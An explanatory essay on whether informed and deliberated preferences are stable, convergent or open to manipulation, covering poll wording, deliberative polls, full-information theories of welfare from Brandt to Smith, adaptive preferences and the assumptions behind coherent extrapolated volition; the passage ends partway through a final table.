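# Whether Informed Preferences Are Stable, Convergent or Manipulable Under Deliberation

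## What stable, convergent and manipulable preferences are

People often change their views on public questions after they learn more and argue with others. Political scientists, economists and philosophers are interested in these later views because they seem to be a better guide to what someone wants than an unprepared answer to a pollster. How good a guide they are depends on three properties. A preference is *stable* if the person gives the same answer when asked again, keeps to it over time, and would have reached it through a different process. Preferences *converge* when disagreement between people falls. They are *manipulable* to the extent that someone can change them without giving people a good reason to change their minds.

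Answers given without preparation can change a great deal with the wording of the question. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact on results* (Morris, 2026) reports a survey that asked a sample of 1,035 US adults two questions about legal status for undocumented immigrants, with unrelated items in between. Respondents favoured a "path to citizenship" by 76% to 18%, but only 45% favoured "amnesty" and 47% opposed it. Morris attributes the difference entirely to wording, and counts 51% of respondents as contradicting themselves on immigration.

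That is probably too strong. The "path to citizenship" item covered only immigrants who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check. The "amnesty" item had no such conditions, so a person could consistently support the path and reject the amnesty. Stanford Public Pulse's *Pathways to Citizenship*, a review of 18 surveys, suggests that such conditions account for part of the gap. Support for a pathway ran from 53% to 68% among US adults when the question gave no details, and reached 74% and 79% in two surveys of registered voters that mentioned many years of residence and a background check. Whether the question said "illegal" or "undocumented" made little apparent difference. One survey in the review fits less well: 65% backed a pathway for all undocumented immigrants, and 64% backed legal status for those with jobs, tax payments and no felonies.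 None of these comparisons isolates the word "amnesty", so it is unclear how much of Morris's 31-point gap came from the label and how much from a reasonable response to a narrower policy. We cannot tell the two apart from the percentages alone, and the same problem arises with almost every change of opinion.

### Informed, deliberated and idealised preferences

An *informed preference* is what a person prefers after receiving relevant information, whether or not they have discussed it. A *deliberated preference* is what a person reports preferring after receiving balanced information and discussing the issue with others. An *idealised preference* is what a person would prefer under hypothetical conditions such as full information and faultless reasoning, and nobody observes it directly.

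In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) set five conditions for deliberation, which a discussion can meet to varying degrees: arguments are supported by reasonably accurate factual claims, arguments are answered with contrary arguments, participants talk and listen with respect, they judge arguments on their merits regardless of who makes them, and every view with a significant following gets attention. Everyday political talk meets these conditions poorly because people mostly talk to people like themselves.

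Fishkin and Luskin describe a Danish poll, held before the 2000 referendum on the euro, that shows how a person can be informed without having deliberated. Researchers tested participants' knowledge a few weeks before a weekend event, on arrival, and afterwards. By the time they arrived, both camps knew more than they had at the first test, but supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited the "yes" side, and opponents had mostly learned facts that suited "no". During the weekend, each camp learned the facts it had so far avoided. This finding comes from one poll and concerns knowledge, not opinions.

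The word "informed" causes some confusion because economists use it for something hypothetical. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the informed preferences they would have with all the relevant information, which are called idealised preferences above. A weekend of briefing and discussion supplies only some of that information. Treating a deliberated preference as an estimate of an idealised one therefore requires assuming that more briefing and discussion would not reverse the person's change of view.

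### Three tests of stability

The simplest test of stability is to ask the same person the same question twice, with no information or discussion in between. Many people give a different answer the second time. Fishkin and Luskin concede that some of the individual change in their polls could be "random bouncing-around of still-underdeveloped attitudes". They use the political scientist Philip Converse's word *nonattitudes* for answers with almost no thought behind them.

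*Persistence* is how much of an opinion change remains at a later survey. If someone moves from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale over a weekend and answers 5 a year later, a third of the change has persisted. Researchers also need to resurvey comparable people who did not take part, since everyone's views may have drifted in the meantime. In a Stanford Woods Institute question-and-answer page, the organisers of a US deliberation on climate change summed up earlier follow-ups as "some diminution but also some very surprising persistence". Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a deliberation on the single currency after which participants still had their new knowledge three months later, but this does not show that their opinion changes lasted, since a person can remember every fact and drift back to the old opinion.

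The last test is for *path dependence*, which means that people who start with the same views end with different ones depending on the order of information, the people they deliberate with or the procedure. One person can't deliberate under two sets of conditions from the same starting point, so researchers have to split similar people at random into two groups, vary the conditions between them and compare the groups' average views at the end. A preference can persist and still be path dependent. Suppose a woman hears the case for a new reactor before the case against, comes out in favour and stays in favour for ten years. Her preference is path dependent if the reverse order would have left her opposed.

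Path dependence is the most serious problem for idealised preferences. If what a person ends up wanting depends on the order in which she learns things, then there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew everything until someone specifies that order.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, such as a subliminal message. Others define it as trickery that leads the target into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. A third group defines it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or the threat of a friend's disapproval. Each account misses cases that another covers. For instance,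 nagging is neither hidden nor deceptive, and misdirection can work without pressure.

The *manipulability* of a process is how far someone can move its outcome by means that give participants no good reason to change their minds. This definition does not require a choice between these accounts. To measure manipulability, a researcher holds the arguments fixed, varies something that is not a reason (a label, the running order, the moderator's manner) and sees how far the average answer moves.

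Selecting which facts to present is a harder case. A surgeon may truthfully report either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. A briefing booklet can likewise contain nothing false and still steer its readers by what it leaves out. Some defenders of such framing reply that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, so deliberately choosing one cannot be manipulation. The encyclopedia entry gives the counterexample of a commuter on a packed train who uses the crowding as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The commuter was bound to bump into people anyway, but that does not excuse the deliberate shove. Similarly, whoever runs a deliberation has to put some argument first, and whether this is manipulation depends on whether they pick it for its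 effect.

Comparing opinions before and after discussion does not show why they changed. Support for a bypass might rise from 40% to 55% after a day of discussion because participants saw traffic counts they had not known about, or because the moderator sighed whenever an opponent spoke. In *Change for the Better*, Neblo treats this as the central gap in the case for deliberative reform. He argues that a change in opinion is no ground for thinking discussion improved it, unless the change came about through reasons and not through conformity or social power.

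To close the gap, Neblo looks at who moves and towards whom. If discussion filters out racial hostility, for example, hostile participants should move towards the others, while the others stay roughly where they were. If the two sides meet halfway, that explanation fails. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) lists three patterns that a group's social dynamics alone could produce: members converge on one attitude, they become more extreme on the side where the group began, or they move towards the attitudes of its more advantaged members. The paper rightly separates these patterns from their sources, since a group may also converge because someone made a good point.

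### How a deliberative poll works

Much of the evidence on deliberated preferences comes from one procedure. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the *deliberative poll* in 1988. According to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling* (2009), the first took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people spent two days on crime policy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling* gives a count of over 150 so far, in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. The steps are these:

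1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, interview people about their views and invite them to an event. They usually pay those who come, so that poorer people can attend.
2. Those who accept receive briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks the text for balance and accuracy.
3. At the event, usually a weekend, organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator encourages the quiet, restrains the talkative and sees that every major argument gets a hearing.
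4. Each group draws up questions, which participants then put to a panel of experts and policymakers with opposing views.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Nobody asks the groups for a verdict or a consensus.

Online versions follow the same plan. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses sessions in which people meet in online rooms, typically of 5 to 12. Software manages the queue of speakers and ends each turn after 45 seconds.

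Opinions can also shift between the two questionnaires for reasons unrelated to the event. News breaks, people answer carelessly, and a first interview may set them thinking. Many organisers therefore add a *control group* of comparable people who answer the same surveys but don't deliberate. Goyal and colleagues had two large control groups, in which the spread of opinion narrowed on 69 of 71 questions in one poll and on 43 of 44 in the other. Without a control group, an organiser would have credited much of that narrowing to the discussions.

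Some control groups answer only the final survey, so researchers can compare averages but cannot track how individuals in the group changed. Even with a good control group, researchers cannot separate the effects of the booklet, the moderator and the panel. Nor does a control group settle an old objection, which Participedia attributes to Everett Ladd, that participants may behave differently just because they know researchers and television cameras are watching.

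### A worked example

*Convergence* is a fall in disagreement, and researchers measure it either by the variance of everybody's answers or by the gap between groups. The sample variance is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1),

where xᵢ is one person's answer, x̄ the mean and n the number of people. Take five people who rate a proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and two ways in which their discussion might end.

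| | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Cat | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Dan | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Eve | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sample variance | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Dan and Eve's mean minus Ann and Ben's | 4 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Kendall's τ with "before" | – | 1 | 0 |

In both cases the mean stays at 5 and the variance falls by three quarters. The five final answers are also the same, though not always held by the same people, so a pollster who saw only the totals could not tell A from B. In A, everybody moves halfway to the mean and keeps their place in the order. In B, Ben goes from mild opponent to strongest supporter, Dan ends up mildly against, and the two former supporters are now, on average, slightly less favourable than the two former opponents.

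Kendall's rank correlation, τ, picks this up. It compares every pair of people before and after:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

C is the number of pairs whose order stays the same, D is the number whose order reverses, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, here 10. In case A all 10 pairs keep their order, so τ = 10/10 = 1. In case B Ann stays below Ben and Eve, Cat stays below Dan and Eve, and Dan stays below Eve. The other five pairs reverse, so τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0. Goyal and colleagues use τ as their measure of *opinion mixing*, the change in who holds higher or lower positions than whom. A lower τ means more mixing. (Real answers include many ties, which they break by adding the same small random number to a person's answers before and after.)

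On their reading, case A fits conformity or a statistical drift towards the average, and case B suggests that people reconsidered. Both inferences are weak. The five people in A might all have learned that the proposal would do less good and less harm than either camp believed, which would be a good reason to move inwards. Case B is roughly what careless answers would produce, since τ is close to 0 when many people answer at random. People's order also changes a lot without deliberation. In the control groups, the median τ across questions was only 0.296 in one poll and 0.385 in the other. At 0.296, about 35% of pairs of people switch order between two surveys. Among participants, τ was about 0.05 lower, and only that extra reordering can count as an effect of the event.

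### Who relies on the answers

Organisers of public consultations use deliberated preferences in real decisions. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo randomly selected 275 residents to deliberate on infrastructure projects, and its local congress voted to fund the twelve they ranked highest. A year later one of Greece's two main parties let 153 citizens of Marousi choose its candidate for mayor. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes such results as the conclusions the public would reach if it had a better chance to become informed. That description requires that another sample, with a different moderator and running order, would have reached much the same conclusions. It does not require convergence, because a divided sample can still take a vote.

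Welfare theorists who follow Harsanyi judge how well off people are by their informed preferences. They need each person's informed preferences to be stable, but they don't need different people's preferences to converge. If what a person would want depended on what she read first, they would have no fixed standard for her welfare.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also requires convergence. Under this proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, but only where those wishes agree, so the amount of agreement determines how much the AI may do.

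## Philosophical arguments about fully informed preferences

Harsanyi's theory of welfare is one of the *full-information theories*, according to which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two cases that make such theories attractive. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy, so getting what she wants would do her no good. Someone else has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, but he would love it if he tried it. In both cases, the better-informed desire seems to be the better guide to the person's good.

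Full-information theories are *subjective*, in Sobel's sense, because a person's informed desire for something makes it good for them, rather than indicating a value it already had. These theories need *uniqueness*, meaning that there must be one answer to what the informed person would want. They also need *authority*, meaning that this answer must have some claim on the actual person, who may never learn the relevant facts. Most objections to the theories challenge either uniqueness or authority.

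### What each theory idealises

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. As Velleman (1988) describes the procedure in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient starts from the accepted science of his day, other facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. He then repeatedly and vividly pictures all of this information that could affect a particular desire. Someone who wanted to avoid flying, for example, would go over the accident figures again and again, and the wish would count as rational if it survived. Brandt called this value-free reflection because nobody tells the patient what he ought to want.

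Other philosophers ask what a person's fully informed self would advise her to do, rather than what that self would want for itself. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, explains why with an example. A woman who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the times, but her fully informed self has no desire to look them up because she already knows them. In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error.

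In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reissue of a 1989 symposium paper, David Lewis (2009) offers a theory of value in general. He defines a value as anything of the appropriate kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. According to Sobel, these conditions require a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions that his definition leaves to settle. The answer matters because, if "we" covers all of humanity, something is a value only if everybody would value it under those conditions.

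Michael Smith's theory, from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, is the most demanding. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, describes Smith's fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, uses her imagination properly and makes no mistakes about means and ends. She is not depressed or apathetic, and she wants her desires to form a coherent and justified pattern. Smith added that nobody has any reasons for action unless everyone who met these conditions would come to have the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

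| Theory | What it idealises | Must one person's verdict be unique? | Must different people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Scientific knowledge, logic, vivid and repeated attention | Yes | No |
| Railton | Vivid knowledge of self and circumstances, reasoning | Yes | No |
| Lewis | Imagination | Yes | Only those who count as "we" |
| Smith | Beliefs, imagination, reasoning, mental health, coherence of desires | Yes | Yes |

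### Whether there is only one verdict

In 1994 Sobel thought the whole approach unworkable. The argument of Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, her adviser must know what each would be like for her.
2. The adviser can know some of those lives only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave her unable to experience another as she would have done without it.
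4. So no single adviser can know all the lives in the way that ranking them requires.

Sobel gives the example of a person's possible first kisses. After the adviser has experienced a few of them, she can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible way round this problem. The adviser lives each life in turn, forgetting it before the next begins, and gets all her memories back at the end. He had two objections to this proposal, which the essay by crazy88 summarises. Suddenly remembering a life, alongside hundreds of others, may be so unlike living it that the adviser can no longer judge what it was worth. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to advise her would go mad.

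The order of the lives may matter too. In his 2009 paper, Sobel describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours, and the tester varies the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first one. This works because a clean palate puts the taster back roughly where she began. There is no comparable way to reset someone between a life in a convent and a life in the army, so the adviser's verdict on those two lives could depend on their order.

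Sobel also pointed out that people change as they age, so the adviser we get by idealising a woman at 20 may disagree with the one we get by idealising her at 60. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and combining the advisers requires a rule for trading off their views. The LessWrong essay suggests a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Simulated versions of the person, from various starting times and along various paths, would vote and trade with each other. Each member lives only one life, so none of them needs amnesia.

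The parliament's single verdict depends on the voting rule and on who gets a seat, and no member can compare her own life with all the others. The essay defends the model only as a way for an AI to estimate what a person values, for use in coherent extrapolated volition. Some error is acceptable in an estimate but not in a definition of the person's good, because there would be nothing else for the definition to approximate.

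A more modest reply is to idealise less. Someone choosing between two jobs needs an accurate idea of both, but she doesn't need to know every life she might have led. This preserves most everyday uses of informed preference, but not its use in ranking whole lives. Sobel's view seems to have softened. By 2009 he considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being, though he admitted that the first-kiss problem and similar ones still needed an answer.

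Velleman's objection to Brandt does not depend on exotic experiences. It concerns the many ways of presenting the same facts:

1. A person can bring a fact to mind only in some form, such as a sentence, a number or a picture.
2. Different forms of one fact can produce different desires, even in someone who understands them all.
3. Brandt asks for vivid representation, but no single form is the neutral one.
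4. So what a person would want after the therapy may depend on the form in which the facts reached her.

Brandt has a good answer to the simple case of the surgeon's two ways of reporting the same risk. The patient will see that the two figures are equivalent if the surgeon shows her both. The answer works less well when the choice is between showing her a table of complication rates and showing her a film of the operation. She could see both, but she would see one of them last, and she cannot attend equally to everything. Brandt recognised this limit. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he thought we should bring the outcomes and their probabilities to mind as vividly and equally as possible, and accept that we will fall short of ideal rationality.

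A defender could also accept that there are several permissible end points. Let P be the set of acceptable procedures, each with its own order and presentation of the facts, and write x ≻ₚ y if the person would prefer x to y after procedure p. Then

x is better for her than y if and only if x ≻ₚ y for every p in P.

Suppose that P contains three procedures. She ranks diplomacy last after all three, but she ranks nursing first after two of them and farming first after the third. Nursing and farming are then both better for her than diplomacy, and neither is better than the other. That seems sensible, since people often have more than one good option. But if we add a fourth procedure after which she ranks diplomacy first, no option is better for her than any other. A defender therefore needs a reason to exclude odd procedures from P other than disliking their results.

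### Why the adviser's opinion should count

David Enoch, in a 2005 article called "Why Idealize?", argued that subjectivists have no such reason. As Sobel reports it, the argument turns on a comparison with a watch. We replace the battery because there is a correct time and we want the watch to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch could not be wrong, and there would be no point in changing the battery. Applied to desires, the argument becomes:

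1. If desires make things good, there is no prior fact about what is good for desires to get right.
2. The natural reason to improve a procedure is that it will then get some prior fact right.
3. So subjectivists cannot use that reason for replacing actual desires with informed ones.
4. If they idealise merely because it yields more plausible results, the move is ad hoc.

Sobel replies that there is a prior fact to get right, which is what marriage to the sweetheart would be like, not how valuable it would be. He borrows the idea of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A woman who is wrong about what the marriage would be like wants the marriage she imagines, and in a sense does not want the one she would get. Correcting her picture therefore assumes nothing about what she ought to want.

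This reply seems to answer Enoch where the idealisation consists of better information about the options. It gives less support to the extra conditions in Smith's theory, since someone can have a perfectly accurate picture of two options and still have incoherent desires. Sobel also accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast, which brings back his objection from 1994. Enoch conceded that his argument has little force against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. He answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

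Even a perfect forecast might not give the adviser authority. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks whether she would still be the right person to consult. One version of the argument is:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. To become fully informed about very different lives, she would have to go through experiences that change what she cares about.
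3. The adviser who results may have concerns that the actual person does not share and would not want to have.
4. So the adviser's preferences need not have any authority over her.

According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati's attack starts from the first premise. If a woman is devoted to her parish, and her adviser finds parish life tedious after sampling other lives for a few centuries, she could reasonably ask why the adviser's boredom should matter to her.

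Railton's theory partly answers this, because his adviser says what she would want her actual self to want, not what she would choose for herself. She might well recommend the parish for someone with that woman's attachments. One of Sobel's objections from 1994 is that a fully informed adviser could still give bad advice. Used to a far richer existence, she might see the ordinary person much as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

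Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the theory differently. He takes Rosati's complaint to be that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, although these may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. He replies that those ideals are among her motivations, so the adviser would take them into account. This reply works as long as she would keep the ideals after getting the extra information. If the information changes the woman's devotion itself, we still have to decide whether the adviser should respect it.

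Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a fully informed adviser could not reasonably want someone to acquire a desire that it would be irrational for them to acquire. Her recommendations therefore depend on what she could reliably tell them. On this view the parish-goer need not defer to an experience that nobody could communicate to her. But her good then depends only on the information that she could be told and could rationally act on, rather than on full information.

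Sobel thinks critics give too much weight to the difference between people and their informed selves. A visitor who asks local people which restaurants are good relies on desires she does not yet have, and she doesn't find them alien. But the visitor expects to remain much the same person, whereas Rosati's cases involve people who would not. Murphy (1999) cites a related worry from Sobel's earlier paper, that what people value depends partly on limits that full information removes. For example, someone who could never run out of time might not understand why a person with one life cares so much about how she spends it.

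Loeb (1995) argues in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that authority matters because a person might have no reason to take an interest in her own good if it were not tied to her motivations. He finds this tie undeniably attractive. A rival theory could assume that everyone desires their own good, whatever it turns out to be, but Loeb replies that we can then ask why anyone should have that desire. According to Sobel, Loeb also doubted that anyone could get a perfect forecast of all her options. Together, these points raise a difficulty for full-information theories. The theories are attractive because they link a person's good to motivation, but if nobody could ever be fully informed, that motivation is not one the actual person has or could come to have.

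### Smith's claim that rational people would converge

Unlike Railton and Brandt, Smith cannot allow two fully informed people to want different things, because he argued that there are reasons for action only if fully rational people would converge in what they want. He argued separately that we can be fairly confident that they would.

Smith's case for the first claim goes back to his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989). In his example, people raised in Leningrad love Leningrad and people raised in Berlin love Berlin. A Leningrader may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd for him to *disapprove* of them for loving Berlin, because they are not making a mistake. Smith thinks that we do disapprove of someone who cares only for himself and not for justice, and that this makes sense only if that person is making a mistake. He might not be making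 one if fully rational people could differ about justice as they differ about cities.

The argument shows at most what our moral attitudes presuppose, and the presupposition could be false. Smith accepted this in 1989, writing that if no principles of the required kind are valid, all judgements that something is right are strictly false, and we might then have to revise our idea of rightness.

Smith's idea of convergence allows people to have different tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. He counts the preference as part of the circumstances, so people with opposite tastes can still agree about what to do in each set of circumstances. In his 1999 paper, Sobel admires this move but shows how much disagreement it leaves. He uses Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but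 is happy to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He opposes cruelty even in a situation where he would want to be cruel, so his opposition is an ideal. Full convergence would require all rational people to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and to share every ideal. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion. Smith would have to say that full rationality either removes such personal ideals or gives them to everyone.

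Sobel also rejects the charge that without convergence our reasons would be arbitrary. He could rationally lack his preference for chocolate ice cream, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. People would also still have things to argue about. Two friends can disagree about whether a third has reason to take a job, and on Sobel's view one of them is wrong about what she would want after proper deliberation. His reply seems right for personal projects, but it does less to answer Smith's worry about justice, since on Sobel's view a thoroughly rational person might have no reason to care about justice.

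The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) supports Smith's confidence by comparing desires with *a priori* beliefs, which people can hold without evidence from experience. We expect people to agree once they have made such beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible, and the post argues that we have just as much reason to expect their desires to converge. Two people who disagree about a theorem cannot both be right, so each has a reason to look for a mistake. The comparison is weaker than it looks because two people whose coherent desires differ have no such reason unless we already accept that one of them must be in error, which is the point in dispute.

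Lillehammer observes that Smith's claim is interesting only if we can imagine rational people failing to converge. This could happen in two ways. People might start from desires so different that the same facts and reasoning do not lead them to agree. Or the end points might be path dependent, so even two people who began with identical desires could reach different ones. Sobel's and Velleman's objections to uniqueness are therefore also objections to convergence, except where every acceptable procedure leads everyone to the same answer. An objection to convergence need not be an objection to uniqueness, because each person could have exactly one informed verdict even if no two people's verdicts agreed.

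In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that morality is a matter of reason and that value depends on what people would desire under certain conditions, but he no longer thinks the argument in his earlier book can establish this. He now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

### Preferences that adapt to a lack of options

All these theories treat ignorance and poor reasoning as the main faults in actual preferences. Jon Elster described a different fault in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, without intending to or noticing. Elster called the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences*. He distinguished them from preferences that people shape on purpose, as a Stoic does when he trains himself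 to want little.

The fox falsely believes the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him, but a preference can also adapt without any false belief. Suppose a girl grows up in a village where no woman has ever gone to university, and she comes to feel no wish to go. She could learn about the fees, the courses and what graduates earn, understand all of it, and still prefer to stay. The lack of options has affected what she cares about, and learning the facts doesn't change that.

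A full-information theorist can fairly reply that a perfect forecast requires more than a list of facts. The girl would also need to know how university life would feel, and Brandt would have her picture it repeatedly, which might well revive the wish. However, an accurate forecast of her feelings has to be based on her as she is. If years without the option have left her unable to enjoy study, she correctly foresees that she would not enjoy it, and there is no error for information to correct. The theorist could ask what she would want after three years at university, but those years would shape her tastes too, and Rosati would ask why the graduate's preferences should have authority over the girl in the village.

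A match between someone's preferences and her options proves little, because plenty of people like what they have for good reasons. Elster thought it more revealing to see what happens when the options change. Suppose a village girl who can't go to university says she doesn't want to. If she starts to want a place once she can have one, and loses interest again when she can't, her options were probably shaping her preference. If she has tried both lives and still chooses the village when she could go to university, there is much less reason to suspect this. The test requires a real change in what she can do, and giving her more information doesn't provide one. Until her options change, she may give the same answer in every survey for decades, so the persistence of her preference is poor evidence of its authority.

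## What coherent extrapolated volition assumes about agreement

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a starting goal for an AI far more capable than any human. A theory of welfare has to say what one person would want under ideal conditions, but for CEV a machine must be able to work this out for everyone alive, and enough of the answers have to agree.

The proposal starts by distinguishing a decision from a *volition*. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Asking for box A is his decision, but his volition is box B because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would treat much harder questions in the same way, by modelling Fred's mind and working out how his wishes would change. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a *dynamic*.

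### The conditions of the extrapolation

Four conditions describe how the AI should change its model of each person. *Knowing more* covers cases like Fred's boxes. *Thinking faster* includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought and prefer it.

*Being more the people we wished we were* deals with desires that a person disowns. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred of Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.

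*Having grown up farther together* means that the AI also models how people influence one another. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become in a padded cell, and he hoped that social life would make people kinder. Because the extrapolation includes these influences, its result may depend on who talks to whom, as it may in a real deliberation.

Under two more clauses, a person's volition should draw only on the desires she would want it to draw on, and the AI may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that. CEV is therefore an *initial dynamic*, meant mainly to find out what people would want in its place. The programmers still have to supply a first definition, because they can't ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he were wiser without some idea of what "wiser" means. But they can ask what he would count as wisdom if he knew more, and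 then repeat the question with his improved answer.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable. He calls these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is the range of answers the extrapolation might give, due to chance or because the AI can't compute the answer. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, there is spread in his volition about bananas. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it once he had it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard it explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, and at long distance, he would find the volition incomprehensible.

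*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and without strong opposition. A clear and strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so coherence differs from a majority vote. The AI needs more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake.

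If wishes fail to cohere on a particular question, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to decide. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, and must not guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might not want anything coherent. The programmers could then try another plausible definition of "want", but only from a small set, because a longer search would let them keep going until they found a result they liked. Yudkowsky's example of an acceptable rule varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders of evaluation.

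Later in the same document, Yudkowsky questions the rules about coherence. He worries that they would make the starting procedure, or "initial dynamic", too hard to improve, because people who have to compromise on everything would also have to compromise on how to end that requirement. He therefore moves the rules to a list of features that people might choose afterwards. The initial dynamic could still include them, but only if they didn't obstruct its replacement.

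### What the later statement changed

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement on a website about AI alignment, keeps the rule of acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It describes people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, but it does not include growing up together. It treats the wish to be a better person as a matter of self-knowledge and self-control, and notes that this leaves open which parts of a person should control the others.

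Arbital advises against giving CEV as a goal to the first very advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right on a first attempt. That AI should carry out limited tasks instead. People with different values could agree beforehand to try CEV with a later AI, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on an experiment. The page notes that such agreement is easier before anybody knows the result.

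Arbital also treats some failures to find agreement as a sign of a bad procedure. Almost everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If a procedure found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers should suspect that they had chosen a silly procedure. This is sensible engineering, but it makes CEV weak evidence that people agree, because a procedure has to find some agreement to be considered acceptable. The page does warn that if the programmers tried a dozen procedures, the one they kept would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

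Finally, the Arbital version gives the project's contributors a veto. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he suggested a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the outcome. The Arbital version replaces this judge with the contributors' joint extrapolated volition. If they would reject the result under that extrapolation, the AI runs the main extrapolation again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If they would reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. This protects against a selfish majority, but a fault in the extrapolation could also affect the contributors' verdict.

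### Four separate assumptions

CEV relies on four assumptions about people's extrapolated wishes. To distinguish them, let w(i, r, d) be what person i would want on a given question after route r under definition d. The route includes the people around her and the order in which she hears the arguments. The definition is the programmers' choice of what counts as knowing more, thinking better and so on.

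| Assumption | Meaning | Does CEV need it? | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has a usable end point | w(i, r, d) gives an answer that is not self-contradictory | For enough people, on questions where the AI acts | Muddle reduces that person's influence |
| The route matters little | w changes little with r | On questions where the AI acts | The AI counts the variation as spread and leaves options open |
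| Different people overlap | w is similar for many people | On at least some questions | The AI leaves the question alone, or shuts down |
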